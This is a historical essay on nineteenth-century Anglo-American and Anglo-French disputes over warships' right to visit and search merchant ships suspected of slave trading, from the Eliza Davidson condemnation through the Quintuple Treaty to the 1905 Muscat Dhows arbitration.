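The *Eliza Davidson* was a twelve-year-old brig from New York that belonged to three men in Baltimore. On 16 December 1839 one of them, John Mattison, chartered it in Havana to Teran, who had agreed to buy the *Catharine* that summer. Teran paid $8,500 in advance for two years' use. He was to hire and feed the crew, pay for repairs, direct the voyages and return the ship at the end. The contract required an American captain and set a $5,000 penalty if Teran used the ship in any way American law forbade.

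The new captain, Alexander Hanna, reached the Gallinas river, south of Sierra Leone, on 26 February. He delivered most of his cargo to José Alvarez, a well-known slave trader, and then sailed along the coast to collect 130 tons of rice for him. Commander Joseph Denman of the *Wanderer* seized the brig on 4 April. He found three African boys aboard, one of them related to a local pilot. The court treated the other two, Enjahe and Wurrah, as slaves.

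Hanna did not mention the boys when the court first questioned him. He later said that he had taken them on a short trip to learn English and wait at table. His steward had heard him say that he would "carry them home to be with his children" if no warship troubled him. Enjahe testified that a trader had bought him and his mother inland for rum, cloth and cutlasses and sold them to a slave factory (a trading post that held captives for shipment) on the Gallinas. There the men wore manacles and the women iron collars. Enjahe had heard the white man in charge say that the brig would take everyone held there once the captain found them rice. Hanna admitted seeing thirty or forty people in chains at the place.

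This was strong evidence of slave trading, but the court had no power over an American slaver, so it had to find that the ship was Spanish. The judges gave two reasons for this finding. The first was that the charter was "a virtual bill of sale". Witnesses for the captors testified that an American ship of that size would have been worth little more than half of $8,500 at seven or eight years old, and this one was older. The judges reasoned that nobody would pay more than a ship's full price to charter it for two years. The figures in the *Catharine* case support this reasoning, since the Martinez firm had agreed to buy that ship outright for $7,750.

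The judges also held that the ship would have been Spanish even if the charter had been genuine. English commercial law treated a hirer with complete control of a ship as its owner in lawsuits over its debts. They argued that if Teran was liable as the owner, the ship should take his nationality. This argument is much less convincing, because a rule about who pays a ship's bills does not settle which country's law governs it at sea. By the same reasoning, any American who hired out his ship to a foreigner for a long period could lose the protection of his flag without his government's consent.

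No one presented a defence. The Baltimore owners made no claim, and the court refused Hanna time to fetch witnesses because the owners had not authorised him to act for them. On 18 April the judges condemned the ship and freed the two boys. Three English members of the crew went before a local court for slave trading. Palmerston approved the condemnation in September, after the government's legal adviser had agreed that the ship was properly Spanish.

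The judges called the charter a clumsy trick and had little trouble assessing it once they had read it. But the charter was aboard the *Eliza Davidson*, and a British officer could read it only by boarding the ship while it flew American colours. British cruisers had visited the ship three times on the coast before Denman seized it.

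## The British boardings of 1839–1841 and the claim to a right of visit

By 1841 British officers off Africa had boarded a number of ships under American colours, though no treaty allowed them to. That year, after repeated American protests, British ministers set out a legal defence. They agreed that a British officer could not search an American merchant ship in peacetime. But they claimed a right of visit, under which he could board a ship to check whether it was entitled to the flag it flew. The American government replied that this was the right of search under a milder name.

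### The five boardings

Carlisle (2012), in *The Right of Search Controversies, 1839-1842 and 1857-1858*, lists the five ships whose boardings caused the most anger. The *Termagant*, under Lieutenant Henry Seagram, stopped the *Iago* and the *Douglas*. The *Lynx* stopped the *Hero*, the *Grecian* stopped the *Susan*, and the *Forester* stopped the *Mary*. Carlisle thinks there were probably other boardings.

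In July 1841 President John Tyler sent the House of Representatives the diplomatic letters on several of these cases, printed as Tyler's *Seizure of American Vessels*. They show that Seagram seized the *Douglas*, a brig from Duxbury, Massachusetts, on the charge that it had "a suspicious cargo" and was bound on a slaving voyage, with no mention of captives. He then released the ship, and on 29 October 1839 he signed a certificate admitting that he had seized and detained it, so Britain could hardly dispute the seizure itself.

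Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, complained about the *Douglas* in November 1840, more than a year after the seizure. *Chained to History* quotes his protest that month against the "unwarrantable search, detention, and ill-usage" of an American ship and its crew. Palmerston replied that the government was looking into it. In March 1841 Stevenson sent him the certificate and a letter from the claimant, A. A. Frazar, and asked for an early decision. He wanted compensation for the American owners generally and wanted Britain to punish the officers. In June he was still waiting for an answer.

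Seagram had gone further with the *Iago*, a schooner from New Orleans that left Matanzas, Cuba, in November 1838. Its captain, Adolphe Dupouy, said it was going to trade for palm oil and wood. Seagram boarded and seized it on 21 February 1839 near Cape St Paul, in present-day Ghana, while Dupouy was ashore. He landed the crew and an American passenger there and took Dupouy to Sierra Leone, where Seagram tried to bring a case in the British and Spanish mixed court, alleging that the schooner was equipped for the slave trade. The court would not hear the case, and Dupouy got his ship back on 30 March.

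Stevenson also complained that somebody had broken open the captain's trunk and taken 116 Spanish doubloons. By Dupouy's own account, however, he found 114 doubloons when he searched the sailors, who were evidently his own men. They said they had taken the money because they feared the British would abandon them ashore and destroy the schooner.

The *Hero* left Havana in June 1840 for Ouidah, a slaving port in present-day Benin. The British ship *Lynx* stopped it on 9 August. The British broke open its hatches, and their commander decided to send it to Sierra Leone. He moved part of its crew off and put his own men aboard, but then changed his mind and let the ship go. When it reached Ouidah, the Americans found much of the cargo damaged and also accused the British sailors of stealing supplies.

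In April 1841 Stevenson submitted four more cases. In one, a Lieutenant Watson had found an African boy aboard the *Tigris*, of Massachusetts, taken this as enough evidence of slave trading, and sent the ship to the United States with a British crew.

Ships sailing from Cuba to the slave coast deserved suspicion, and Stevenson did not try to show that these were honest traders. He called it "wholly immaterial" whether a ship was equipped for the slave trade or engaged in it, since only a treaty could give a foreign officer power over the ship. He also had a strong case on the facts, because British ministers were about to defend a brief inspection of papers, and the officers who boarded the *Iago*, the *Hero* and the *Tigris* had gone well beyond that.

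### The notes of 1841

Stevenson found some of his best material in one of Palmerston's own letters, which he quoted back to Palmerston in February 1841. In 1839 Haiti had passed a law ordering the seizure of any slaver, Haitian or foreign. Palmerston warned the Haitian government in January 1840 that it had no right to legislate for foreigners. In peacetime, he wrote, a warship needed a foreign government's consent, usually given by treaty, before it could search or detain a merchant ship "sailing under the flag of, and belonging to" that government's country. If Haiti acted without consent, the other state could demand reparation, even if the ship was a slaver.

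It was a good debating point, but Palmerston had carefully worded the letter to protect only ships that both flew a country's flag and belonged to that country. A Spanish slaver under American colours met only the first condition, and Palmerston based his defence on that distinction.

He tried the argument on Stevenson in conversation that spring. He said the navy had orders not to interfere with ships of countries that had no search treaty with Britain. But slave traders from other countries were abusing the American flag, he argued, and the treaties could not be enforced unless somebody could find out which ships were really American. He thought there was a right to do this, and that a ship's nationality should be judged by its papers rather than its colours. Stevenson answered that his government would never consent "under any form, however limited or modified". He said that a foreign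 officer who boarded a ship to judge whether its papers were genuine was in effect searching it.

Palmerston put the argument in writing in August, shortly before his government fell. *The Spectator*, a London weekly, printed long extracts from the correspondence in *The Right of Search* on 8 January 1842. Palmerston wrote that "flag" was shorthand for nationality. A ship was exempt from search if its papers proved that it was American property, he argued, but no captain could gain the exemption "by merely hoisting a piece of bunting". An officer who met a suspicious ship therefore had to read its papers. He could search the ship if it belonged to a country that had agreed to searches, but he had to let an American ship go even if he was sure it was a slaver.

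Lord Aberdeen, who replaced Palmerston as foreign secretary in September, took the same position more politely. He renounced any claim to "visit and search" American ships in peacetime. He said that the navy visited suspicious ships to find out their nationality, not because they were American. He called this the invariable practice of the British navy and, he believed, of every other navy.

The British argument was simple and had some force. Only American ships had the immunity, and whether a particular ship was American was a question of fact. The flag was poor evidence, since any captain could buy another country's colours for about ten shillings. A rule that forbade officers to look beyond the flag would have given the immunity to anyone who bought an American one. Stevenson had come close to asking for such a rule in February 1840, when he told Palmerston that the American flag was to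 be "the safeguard of all who sail under it", which on its face included Spaniards.

Stevenson's best reply to Aberdeen was an analogy with impressment. Suppose, he wrote, that Britain made treaties with several countries allowing each to search the others' ships for deserters, and that some ships evaded the treaties by flying other countries' flags. By Aberdeen's reasoning, a British officer could then board American ships to check that they were not foreign ships in disguise. He said no independent country would put up with this, and he saw no difference between the two cases except the object of the search.

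The analogy shows a weakness in the British case. Britain needed to inspect American ships only because of promises that Spain and Portugal had made to it. If those promises gave British officers power over American ships, an agreement between two governments could burden a third without its consent.

Sir William Scott had considered almost the same problem in *Le Louis*. He accepted that British ships might "by disguise elude the obligations of British law", but held that Britain had "no right to provide against that inconvenience" by burdening foreign shipping. Walt Whitman, then a young newspaperman, reprinted the passage in an editorial and called it "the right sort of doctrine". Whitman mistakenly thought the statement was recent; Scott had died in 1836.

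### One right or two

Henry Wheaton, the American minister in Berlin, treated "visitation and search" as a single right in his *Enquiry into the validity of the British claim* (1842), as the book's full title shows. Scott had used the same double phrase, and the French term for the whole right was *droit de visite*. Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, published a much angrier pamphlet in January of that year.

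*The Spectator* had reached a similar view. It could not find the distinction between visit and search in Martens, a leading European writer on the law of nations, and pointed out that Scott had treated the two as the same thing. It added that Aberdeen, who was asserting a universal practice, should have checked that it existed before saying he "believed" in it. The paper thought his long argument showed only that it would be useful for other countries to concede the right.

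Earlier lawyers had not discussed a right to check a ship's flag without searching the ship. Their silence is good evidence against Aberdeen's claim about custom, but weaker evidence against the idea itself. Before 1817 there was no network of peacetime search treaties that ships could evade by flying a false flag, so lawyers had little reason to consider the question. Their silence shows that the right was new. Britain therefore needed other states to agree to it, and the United States had plainly refused.

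### The right of approach

American law did allow a warship to take some action against a suspected ship. The leading case was the Supreme Court's 1826 decision in *The Marianna Flora*. Wheaton had published the official report, and Daniel Webster, who became secretary of state in 1841, had been one of the winning lawyers.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Marianna Flora*, the American warship *Alligator*, under Lieutenant Stockton, was hunting pirates and slave traders in the Atlantic in 1821. On 5 November it sighted a Portuguese merchant ship sailing from Bahia to Lisbon. The merchant ship shortened sail and stopped with a flag flying below the masthead. Stockton thought it was in distress and sailed towards it. The Portuguese captain thought the *Alligator* was a pirate and fired. Stockton hoisted his flag, but the firing went on until he came close enough to reply with a broadside.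 He then sent the ship to Boston as a pirate. The district court awarded $19,675 in damages for the detention, but the circuit court reversed the award.

The Portuguese claimants argued in the Supreme Court that Stockton had no right even to approach. Story rejected this in *The Marianna Flora*, holding that a warship looking for pirates and other offenders could sail up to any ship to find out what it was, though the other ship did not have to stop or wait. Stockton's right to approach the Portuguese ship, Story wrote, was "just as perfect as her right of flight". But the right of approach did not include a right of visitation and search, which no warship had in peacetime.

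Story also dealt with officers who went beyond approaching a ship and seized it. American courts had allowed warships to seize American ships on the ocean for breaking American law, and foreign ships there that had broken it in American waters. An officer who did this "seizes at his peril". The seizure was lawful if he proved his case, but otherwise he owed full compensation.

Under this rule, boarding a Spanish ship disguised as an American one was lawful, but boarding an American ship was a trespass, however reasonable the officer's suspicion. This was more defensible than Stevenson's claim that the flag protected everyone under it, because the rule gave false flags no legal protection and put the risk of a mistake on the officer.

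The outcome of the case was more lenient to officers than the rule. Story thought Stockton might properly have released the Portuguese ship, but refused to make him pay damages, because it would be harsh to penalise an officer whenever a court later disagreed with his judgment. A British lawyer could have quoted this reasoning, but Stockton was responding to an attack and had not tried to board a ship to check its flag.

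### Detecting a false flag

Whether approach was enough depended on how much an officer could learn without boarding. He could see how a ship was built and rigged, how it behaved when a warship appeared, and who was on deck, and he could hail it. This would expose a careless fraud, but it was of little use against the Havana traders, who used American-built ships and hired American captains to answer questions. Palmerston was right that a flag seen from another ship proved very little. British officials in Cuba could send the names of suspicious ships, and an American warship could lawfully board them, but American warships were seldom nearby.

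A ship's papers often proved little more than its flag did. A trader who had only bought a flag would have no register, or a badly forged one, and an officer could catch him in a few minutes. But the Havana merchants used genuine American registers, and British officers had found the best evidence against the *Catharine* only by searching its captain.

A visit confined to the ship's papers would have missed the more careful frauds. To catch those, an officer had to question the crew, open the hold and look for hidden letters, which amounted to a search. British ministers made a modest, almost reasonable claim to a right of visit, but they had disclaimed the right of search that would have stopped the traders.

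In June 1844 the Admiralty tried to separate visit from search in new orders to its captains. A captain who suspected a false flag had to hail the ship, sail ahead of it and drop a boat, so that an officer could climb aboard without delaying it. The officer had to be a lieutenant or the ship's second in command, and he had to leave at once if he was satisfied that the flag was genuine. If he was not, he could ask for the papers but could not search the cargo. Before leaving, he had to offer to write in the ship's log why he had come and how long the visit had taken. The captain could order a search only if he concluded that the flag was false.

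Officers who followed these orders would have treated American ships far better than Seagram had. But if the wind was too strong to drop a boat, the captain could order the ship to stop and, as a last resort, force it to. The visiting officer could also compel the master to produce his papers. The American argument applies even to these careful instructions. A visit took less time and did less damage than a search, but both depended on a foreign officer's power to give orders aboard an American ship and back them with guns.

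### Paying for mistakes

On 20 December 1841, Aberdeen wrote to Edward Everett, Stevenson's successor in London. He restated the right of visit and promised compensation when its exercise caused harm. Hansard records that Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, told the Commons in 1843 that his government had never departed from the principles in this letter.

The offer had some merit, since an honest merchant could expect Britain to compensate him for his losses, and officers would have a reason to be careful. In a message to Congress, which Lord John Russell read to the Commons, Tyler said he relied fully on British good faith but did not regard the promise as sufficient security against abuses. Aberdeen himself had admitted that abuses might arise in even the most cautious use of the power.

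The record of the existing claims supports Tyler. By June 1841 Stevenson still could get no answer on the African seizures, though he had pressed the *Douglas* claim for seven months. Britain was not solely to blame, since he did not submit the *Iago* case until two years after Seagram had seized the ship. But an owner in Massachusetts who had to gather evidence from the African coast and send it through two foreign ministries was likely to wait years for his money. Nor could money repair every loss, since Stevenson wrote that sailors had died of disease because of delays on that coast.

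Compensation would sometimes have gone to slave traders, too. British officers had no right to interfere with a slaver that really belonged to Americans, so its owner might have had as good a claim for wrongful detention as a lawful trader in palm oil.

Tyler also argued that Britain, by offering to pay for mistaken visits, was admitting that it had no "perfect right" to make them. The law did give that right to an officer who stopped a ship on good grounds for suspecting piracy, so he owed nothing if he was wrong. Tyler concluded that the two governments might differ more over definitions than over principle. He was correct up to a point, because under either view an officer who boarded an American ship by mistake would leave, and Britain would pay.

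The legal difference still mattered to the people aboard. If Britain had a right of visit, an American captain had to stop when a British warship ordered him to, and was wrong to resist. If a visit was a trespass that Britain would later pay for, he could sail on or even fight, as the crew of *Le Louis* had done. Marshall had held in *The Antelope* that the test of the law of nations was what nations did, so if the United States took the money and let the visits continue, it risked helping to create, over time, the custom that Aberdeen said already existed.

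### Treaties with everyone else

Britain had spent more than twenty years asking other governments for permission to board their ships. Carlisle points out that Britain acted as though it needed treaties with European and Latin American states but not with the United States, and that Americans naturally felt insulted. In September 1841 Stevenson told Webster that the British had failed to get a qualified right of search by agreement and now meant to exercise it "under another, and more offensive form".

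A British minister could answer that the treaties let an officer not only read a ship's papers but also search its hold, detain it and send it to a court, and that Britain did not claim these further powers over American ships. This reply is logically fair, but it fits poorly with Palmerston's letter to Haiti. In it he warned the Haitians that they might owe reparation if they stopped, searched and detained foreign ships, and he did not mention a lesser right to stop ships and read their papers.

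Aberdeen still said that a mutual right of search would be the simplest and most effective solution, but did not offer it again, because the United States had already refused. In his last letter to Aberdeen, Stevenson conceded that such a right, properly secured by treaty, might be compatible with national honour. *The Spectator* concluded, too hopefully, that the Americans would be willing to discuss a treaty once Britain had dealt with their complaints and provided safeguards. John Forsyth had closed the subject in 1834, and in February 1840 he had told the British minister in Washington that President Van Buren regretted being asked again.

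Stevenson was a Virginian slaveholder, and British critics suspected that he was protecting the slave trade. Carlisle calls him hot-headed and thinks his departure helped to calm the dispute. But Everett, a Massachusetts Whig friendly to Britain, also denied the right of visit, so the objection did not depend on one man's interest in slavery. *The Spectator* argued that fear of renewed impressment mattered more than sympathy with slaveholders, and advised the British government to reform or abolish impressment if it wanted American cooperation. Britain gave up the claim to a right of visit in 1858. That year, according to Hansard, one peer said he had never discovered "any principle of law or reason" to support it.

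## France's rejection of the Quintuple Treaty and the French flag in the Indian Ocean

France was the most powerful of the states that let British officers search their merchant ships. It agreed to this in 1831, helped Britain persuade other governments to do the same, and in December 1841 signed a broader agreement, the Quintuple Treaty, with Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia. The French parliament then turned against the arrangement. France refused to ratify the new treaty, and by March 1846 it had also withdrawn from the old system of search. Most of the anger came from a quarrel over Egypt, and the way British officers had used their powers explains little of what happened.

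### The conventions of 1831 and 1833

French governments before 1830 always refused mutual search. Louis-Philippe, who came to the throne in the revolution of that year, needed British friendship because the other European monarchies distrusted him. His ministers accepted mutual search in November 1831, on terms that limited what the British navy could do to French trade.

The *Convention between His Majesty and the King of the French* confined searches to West African waters and a few coastal belts twenty leagues wide. A cruiser could follow a suspect ship out of one of these belts only if it had begun the chase there and kept the ship in sight. The two governments also agreed each year how many cruisers could make searches, and neither could have more than twice as many as the other. Without this limit, Britain could have sent so many cruisers that it made nearly all the searches.

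An officer who boarded a ship had to show the captain his special orders. If he found the papers regular and the voyage lawful, he had to write in the log that he had come only because of those orders. A second convention, signed in March 1833, added an equipment clause and named the ports to which captors had to take their prizes. A French slaver caught off West Africa went to a French court at Gorée, in Senegal, and one caught near Madagascar went to the island of Bourbon, now Réunion. Captors could receive 65 per cent of the net proceeds when a court confiscated a ship. But an officer who stopped a ship without good reason was liable for damages, and his government had to pay them within a year.

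Hardly anyone in France objected. The government joined Britain in inviting other states to accede. Denmark, Sweden, Sardinia, Naples, Tuscany and the Hanseatic towns agreed, but the United States declined. Austria, Prussia and Russia thought it beneath them to join a treaty that others had written, so in December 1838 Britain and France offered them a new one, in which all five would be equal parties.

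### The treaty of 20 December 1841

The Belgian Chambre des Représentants printed the full text of the treaty, in English and French, in *Convention conclue avec l'Autriche, la Grande-Bretagne, la Prusse et la Russie* when Belgium acceded in 1848. Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to declare the slave trade piracy and to forbid their subjects to invest in it. Under Article 2, warships with the proper warrants "may search every merchant vessel" belonging to any of the five powers if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it of slave trading. They could also detain the ship and send it in for trial.

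France rejected the Quintuple Treaty, which granted a right to search ships. Carlisle mistakenly says that France accepted it and that the continental powers conceded only a right of visitation, to check a ship's papers. The mistake about visitation may come from the French version, which uses *visiter* where the English has "search". But the treaty's equipment clause implies a right of search, since an officer could hardly count water casks without searching the ship.

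France had already accepted searches of this kind. The Quintuple Treaty mainly changed where they could happen and how many warships could make them. The new zone ran from the 32nd parallel north, close to Savannah in Georgia, to the 45th parallel south. It stretched from the American coast across the Atlantic and round the Cape of Good Hope to a line that meets the Indian coast near Madras. Only the Mediterranean was expressly excluded. Under the old rules a French ship could sail from Bordeaux to Martinique without entering a search zone, but under the new ones it would spend much of the voyage in one.

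Article 3 let each government decide how many cruisers to send. The negotiators dropped the two-to-one limit because Prussia had so few warships that keeping it would have severely restricted how many cruisers the other powers could send. The reason was sensible, but the change removed the protection that had mattered most to France as the weaker naval power.

The other safeguards remained. A cruiser needed a warrant from the government whose ships it was going to search, so the British could not search French ships under the treaty until France issued the warrants. If a merchant ship was sailing with a warship of its own country, only that warship could search it. Captured ships went to their own country's courts.

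The equipment clause listed ten kinds of suspicious fittings and supplies, adding an unusual quantity of mats to the nine in the 1833 convention. If an officer found any of them, the owner had to prove with "clear and incontrovertible evidence" that the voyage was lawful and that he needed the item for it. He could claim no compensation for the detention even if the court released his ship. The 1833 convention had the same rule, which was hard on honest merchants trading to Africa, and more of them would now be exposed to it.

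### The quarrel over Egypt

Before anyone could sign the draft, relations between Britain and France collapsed. On 15 July 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed, without France, to make Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, whom France had supported, give up most of Syria. Many French people wanted to fight, but their government had to accept the result. Ten days after the agreement, Palmerston invited France to sign the slave trade treaty. Adolphe Thiers, the French prime minister, hesitated to make one treaty after another "with people who have been so bad to us".

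François Guizot, who became foreign minister that October, describes what followed in *Le droit de visite*, a chapter of his memoirs. Palmerston asked again in July 1841. Guizot supported the treaty, but he had several grievances against Palmerston. One was an election speech at Tiverton in which Palmerston accused French troops in Algeria of killing peasants and carrying off their women and children. Guizot told Henry Bulwer, the British chargé d'affaires in Paris, that the treaty would cause him some trouble at home, and that Palmerston had not been agreeable enough for him to accept that trouble just to give Palmerston a success in London.

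Palmerston left office a few weeks later. When Lord Aberdeen raised the matter in October, Guizot replied that he would sign at once, and his ambassador did so on 20 December. The governments had two months to ratify. Guizot had expected complaints from the newspapers and the navy ministry, but he thought the complaints would not last.

### The deputies vote against search

When the opposition leaders planned their attack on the government for the session of January 1842, they at first left the treaty out because they thought it too minor. Adolphe Billault, the deputy for Nantes, made them include it. Shipowners and merchants in the French ports expected rough treatment from the British navy. Some of them also disliked searches because they shipped the goods that slave traders exchanged for captives in Africa.

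Billault opened the debate on 22 January and attacked the conventions of 1831 and 1833 along with the new treaty. Thiers had been a minister when France signed the 1833 convention, and had not objected. He now argued that accepting search would undermine France's long defence of neutral shipping in wartime. Admiral Lalande said that French naval officers disliked seeing the British search French ships, even though they could search British ones in return. Tracy was the only opposition speaker to defend the conventions.

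Guizot replied that all countries already accepted exceptions to the freedom of the seas, for piracy and contraband of war, and that the conventions had merely added human flesh to the list of contraband. The comparison with contraband was weak, because a warship searched for contraband only in wartime and did not need the flag state's consent. But he was right that the treaties did not change the general law of the sea, since they bound only the states that signed them.

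Guizot's supporters had a majority, and few of them wanted to bring him down. But they faced an election that year and did not want only the opposition to appear patriotic. One of them, Jacques Lefebvre, proposed a politer amendment, which expressed confidence that the government would protect French commerce and "the independence of our flag". The Chamber passed it almost unanimously. The polite wording did not help Guizot much, because Lefebvre had told the deputies that he wanted the older conventions to end too.

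Guizot then had officials search the archives of the foreign and navy ministries for evidence of British abuses. They found 17 complaints from French merchants over eleven years. Five or six had led to redress, and the others had failed or been dropped. From 1833 to 1842 Britain had given search powers to no more than 152 cruisers and France to 120, a ratio well below the two-to-one limit. Off West Africa in 1838, the British searched five French ships and the French searched eight British ones. The British searched eleven French ships the following year.

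These figures have large gaps. The French station's reports omitted the number of searches for five of the years, and officials could find reasonably exact British figures only for 1838 and 1839. Guizot was also defending a treaty he had signed. But a merchant with a genuine grievance had good reason to take it to Paris, so 17 complaints in eleven years is still few.

Guizot blamed the outcry on the events of 1840, which had revived an old hatred of England. The timing supports him, since French merchants had lived with searches for ten years without a protest from the Chamber. Sir Robert Peel, the British prime minister, also told Parliament that Palmerston's policy had caused the difficulty, although he had a party interest in saying so. Guizot was less fair to his opponents in his use of figures. They came from a system with a small search zone and a limit on British cruisers, but the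 deputies were voting on a treaty that enlarged the zone and abolished the limit.

### Cass and Ouseley

Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, worked hard to defeat the treaty. In January 1842 he published a pamphlet, signed only "an American", in which he argued that there was no real difference between visiting a ship and searching it. He warned that British officers who boarded American ships to look for slaves would soon be taking sailors again.

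In February he also sent Guizot a formal protest. He conceded that France could make whatever treaty it liked for its own ships, but British ministers were already saying that they had to board American ships to enforce their treaties with other countries. Each new signature, he argued, gave them another reason to do it. This was a fair account of what Palmerston and Aberdeen had written to Stevenson.

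W. G. Ouseley, the diplomat who had warned Palmerston from Rio de Janeiro about the American flag, defended the British position on the right of search in a reply published in London the same year and signed "an Englishman". The treaty gave no cruiser any power over American ships, since the United States had not signed it, but this did not answer Cass's complaint about how British ministers were using such treaties.

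There is little evidence that Cass defeated the treaty, as his admirers in America claimed, or that the French opposition had arranged its campaign with Washington, as people in London wondered. According to Carlisle, some anti-British deputies received the pamphlet well, but it did not stop France from signing. France had already signed the month before. The order of events also counts against the idea that Cass prevented ratification, which was still undecided. The Chamber voted within weeks of the pamphlet's appearance and before Cass sent his protest, and Billault had his own reasons for raising the subject.

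In *Le droit de visite*, Guizot names the speakers who hurt him in January, traces their success to the Egyptian crisis, and gives Cass no part in it. Cass probably supplied arguments to people who had already made up their minds. He may have had more influence on the debates that continued through the spring, when the government was still deciding what to do. He resigned later in 1842, saying that the new British-American treaty, which left the right of search unsettled, had compromised his position.

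### The refusal to ratify

Guizot had told the deputies that the king's government remained free to ratify the treaty however they voted. Some contemporaries thought he could have won in January by threatening to resign, but he would not risk the government over what he considered a secondary question. After the vote he asked for changes to the treaty. The British cabinet refused, mainly because it did not want to appear to give way to French accusations. Aberdeen called that a humiliation Britain could not accept.

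On 19 February 1842 the other four powers exchanged their ratifications in London and left the protocol, the formal record of the exchange, open so that France could ratify later. Guizot told his ambassador that they needed time. But the July elections produced a Chamber just as hostile to search as the last one, and in September he wrote to the French ambassador in Vienna that the treaty was dead for France.

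He now wanted the protocol closed, so that he could defend the conventions of 1831 and 1833 without the larger treaty still pending. Aberdeen and Peel were willing, but they feared the abolitionists in Parliament and wanted another government to propose closing it. Prince Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, agreed to arrange this. Metternich had earlier remarked that he knew of no other government that had backed out of an agreement after inviting others to join it.

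The British and French then spent weeks on the wording of France's refusal. Peel thought a refusal without reasons would sound dictatorial. Aberdeen feared that if France gave its real reasons, Britain would have to answer them in public, because the French had come to believe that the British were "abominable hypocrites" who hid their ambitions behind a humanitarian cause. Guizot sent two drafts, one with no reasons and one that referred vaguely to serious events in France since the treaty was signed. The powers closed the protocol in November.

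### The convention of 1845

This did not save the older conventions, as the deputies next asked the king to abolish the right of search altogether. Guizot waited until relations with Britain improved, after Queen Victoria visited Louis-Philippe in Normandy in 1843. The two governments then each appointed an expert to find a substitute. France chose the duc de Broglie, who had signed the convention of 1833. Britain chose Stephen Lushington, who had represented the owners of *Le Louis* in 1817 and was now judge of the High Court of Admiralty.

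*Convention between Great Britain and France*, an entry in the UK Parliament's treaty records, dates the resulting agreement to 29 May 1845. Each country promised to keep at least 26 warships off West Africa, and each squadron would police its own country's merchant ships. In December, according to The Gazette's *Joint Declaration made on the part of Great Britain and France*, the French squadron was nearly ready to begin. The two governments would hand back their search warrants on 6 March 1846.

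The convention still let a British officer check whether a ship under French colours was really French. The two governments agreed that a flag was evidence of a ship's nationality, but that officers could not always accept it without a check, since pirates and slave traders could otherwise use any flag as cover. This was very close to the right of visit that the United States rejected, and Britain benefited from having another major naval power accept it. But if the ship proved to be French, the officer had to leave, even if he had seen shackles and a slave deck.

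The loss of the French warrants was tolerable off West Africa as long as the French squadron did its work. France had promised far more ships than the American navy usually kept there, and French officers needed no treaty to search French merchant ships. The arrangement was weaker in the Indian Ocean because France had withdrawn its warrants for every zone, including the waters around Madagascar, but had promised a squadron only for West Africa. The convention ran for ten years, and the two governments never restored the search rules of 1831 and 1833.

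### The Brussels Act

By the late nineteenth century the Atlantic slave trade had ended, but traders still carried captives from East Africa to Arabia and the Persian Gulf in dhows, the sailing vessels of the region. Many of the dhows came from Sur, a port in the territory of the Sultan of Muscat, in present-day Oman. The Sultan had agreed by treaty that the British navy could search his subjects' ships. Some dhow owners from Sur therefore obtained French papers and flew the French flag, which protected them from British searches.

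Article 42 of the General Act of the Brussels Conference, signed on 2 July 1890, allowed an officer of any signatory to examine the papers of a ship of less than 500 tons if he suspected it of slave trading or of using a flag fraudulently. This applied in a zone that included the western Indian Ocean, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. The officer could search the cargo only if the flag state had granted that power in a separate treaty.

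Article 32 allowed a signatory to give its flag to a native vessel only if the owner or the person fitting it out was that signatory's subject or lived under its protection. He also had to own land in the district where he applied, or give security for any fines. He and the captain had to show that they had good reputations and, in particular, that they had never been convicted of slave trading.

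In 1891 the French Chamber refused to approve the Act because of its boarding rules, although Article 42 gave foreign officers little more authority than the convention of 1845 had. The other powers wanted France in the agreement, so they let it ratify in January 1892 without those rules. France thus promised to be careful about who could fly its flag, but did not let foreign officers check the papers of ships that flew it.

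### The Muscat dhows

The British objected that France was still giving papers to the Sultan's subjects. Qatar Digital Library's *Muscat Arbitration*, a file from the British government's India Office, describes a dispute over the flags and the owners' claim that their French registration made them *protégés*, people under French protection. The dispute reached a crisis when Muscat quarantined five men with French papers. According to Quimbee's *Case of the Muscat Dhows (Fr. v. Gr. Brit.)*, a summary for law students, the men escaped, the British recaptured them, and France demanded their release.

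In October 1904 Britain and France agreed to send the dispute to arbitrators at The Hague. Britain named Melville Fuller, the chief justice of the United States. France named A. F. de Savornin Lohman, a former Dutch minister, and the King of Italy chose Heinrich Lammasch, an Austrian law professor, as the third member. Their award of 8 August 1905 appears in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Muscat Dhows Case* (1905).

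The arbitrators began with the rule that every sovereign could decide who flew his flag, so France did not violate the Sultan's independence merely by granting its flag to his subjects. But a state could limit this freedom by treaty, and France had done so when it accepted Article 32. The case therefore depended on who counted as a person under a state's protection, which the Act had not defined.

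France wanted a broad meaning, since it could then make a dhow owner eligible for its flag simply by declaring him a *protégé*. The arbitrators rejected this. They pointed out that European governments had once claimed to protect as many local people as they liked in the Ottoman Empire and Morocco, but had accepted limits on the practice in 1863. They extended those limits to Muscat by analogy, and reached three rules:

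- Before 2 January 1892, when France ratified the Brussels Act, it could give its flag to the Sultan's subjects under its own laws alone.
- Owners who had received the flag before that date could keep it for as long as France renewed the permission.
- After that date France could give it only to owners or fitters-out whom it had treated as *protégés* before 1863.

Very few people could qualify under the last rule, because anyone France had protected before 1863 was at least in his forties by 1905. The arbitrators also refused to let the status pass to descendants in Muscat, although Turkey had allowed this in its own territory. An owner could not transfer the flag to another person, or even to another dhow of his own. The Muscat dhows flying the French flag were therefore bound to disappear in time.

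Applying the 1863 date to Muscat was bold, because France had made no such promise about that country. The arbitrators justified it partly by the purpose of Article 32. The signatories wanted only closely supervised native vessels to sail where the slave trade continued, and the arbitrators thought a state could supervise a ship properly only if it had full authority over the owner and crew. By that standard, France lacked the necessary authority over a man who lived in Sur under the Sultan's rule and had nothing French except his papers.

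France did better on the second question, the treatment of dhows that already had the flag. The arbitrators held that France's 1844 treaty with Muscat protected these ships from search even in the Sultan's waters, but the owners, crews and their families remained under the Sultan's jurisdiction.

The arbitrators admitted that this protection helped the slave trade, because traders could easily use the French flag to escape search. They said they had to decide the case on legal grounds alone, much as Scott had in *Le Louis*, and added that the powers could end the abuse entirely if they all accepted Article 42. That was probably too hopeful, because Article 42 would have let a British officer read a dhow's papers, which would have exposed many false flags, but not search the hold if the dhow's French papers were valid.

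## Joint cruising under the Webster–Ashburton Treaty

In August 1842, while France was backing out of the Quintuple Treaty, Britain and the United States avoided the right of search by agreeing that each would keep a squadron off Africa to police ships under its own flag. The two squadrons would cooperate. The treaty helped to calm a dangerous quarrel, and the two governments argued little about British boardings for the next fifteen years. But the American squadron was small, had its base in the wrong place and sailed under orders to put trade first, and it caught few slavers.

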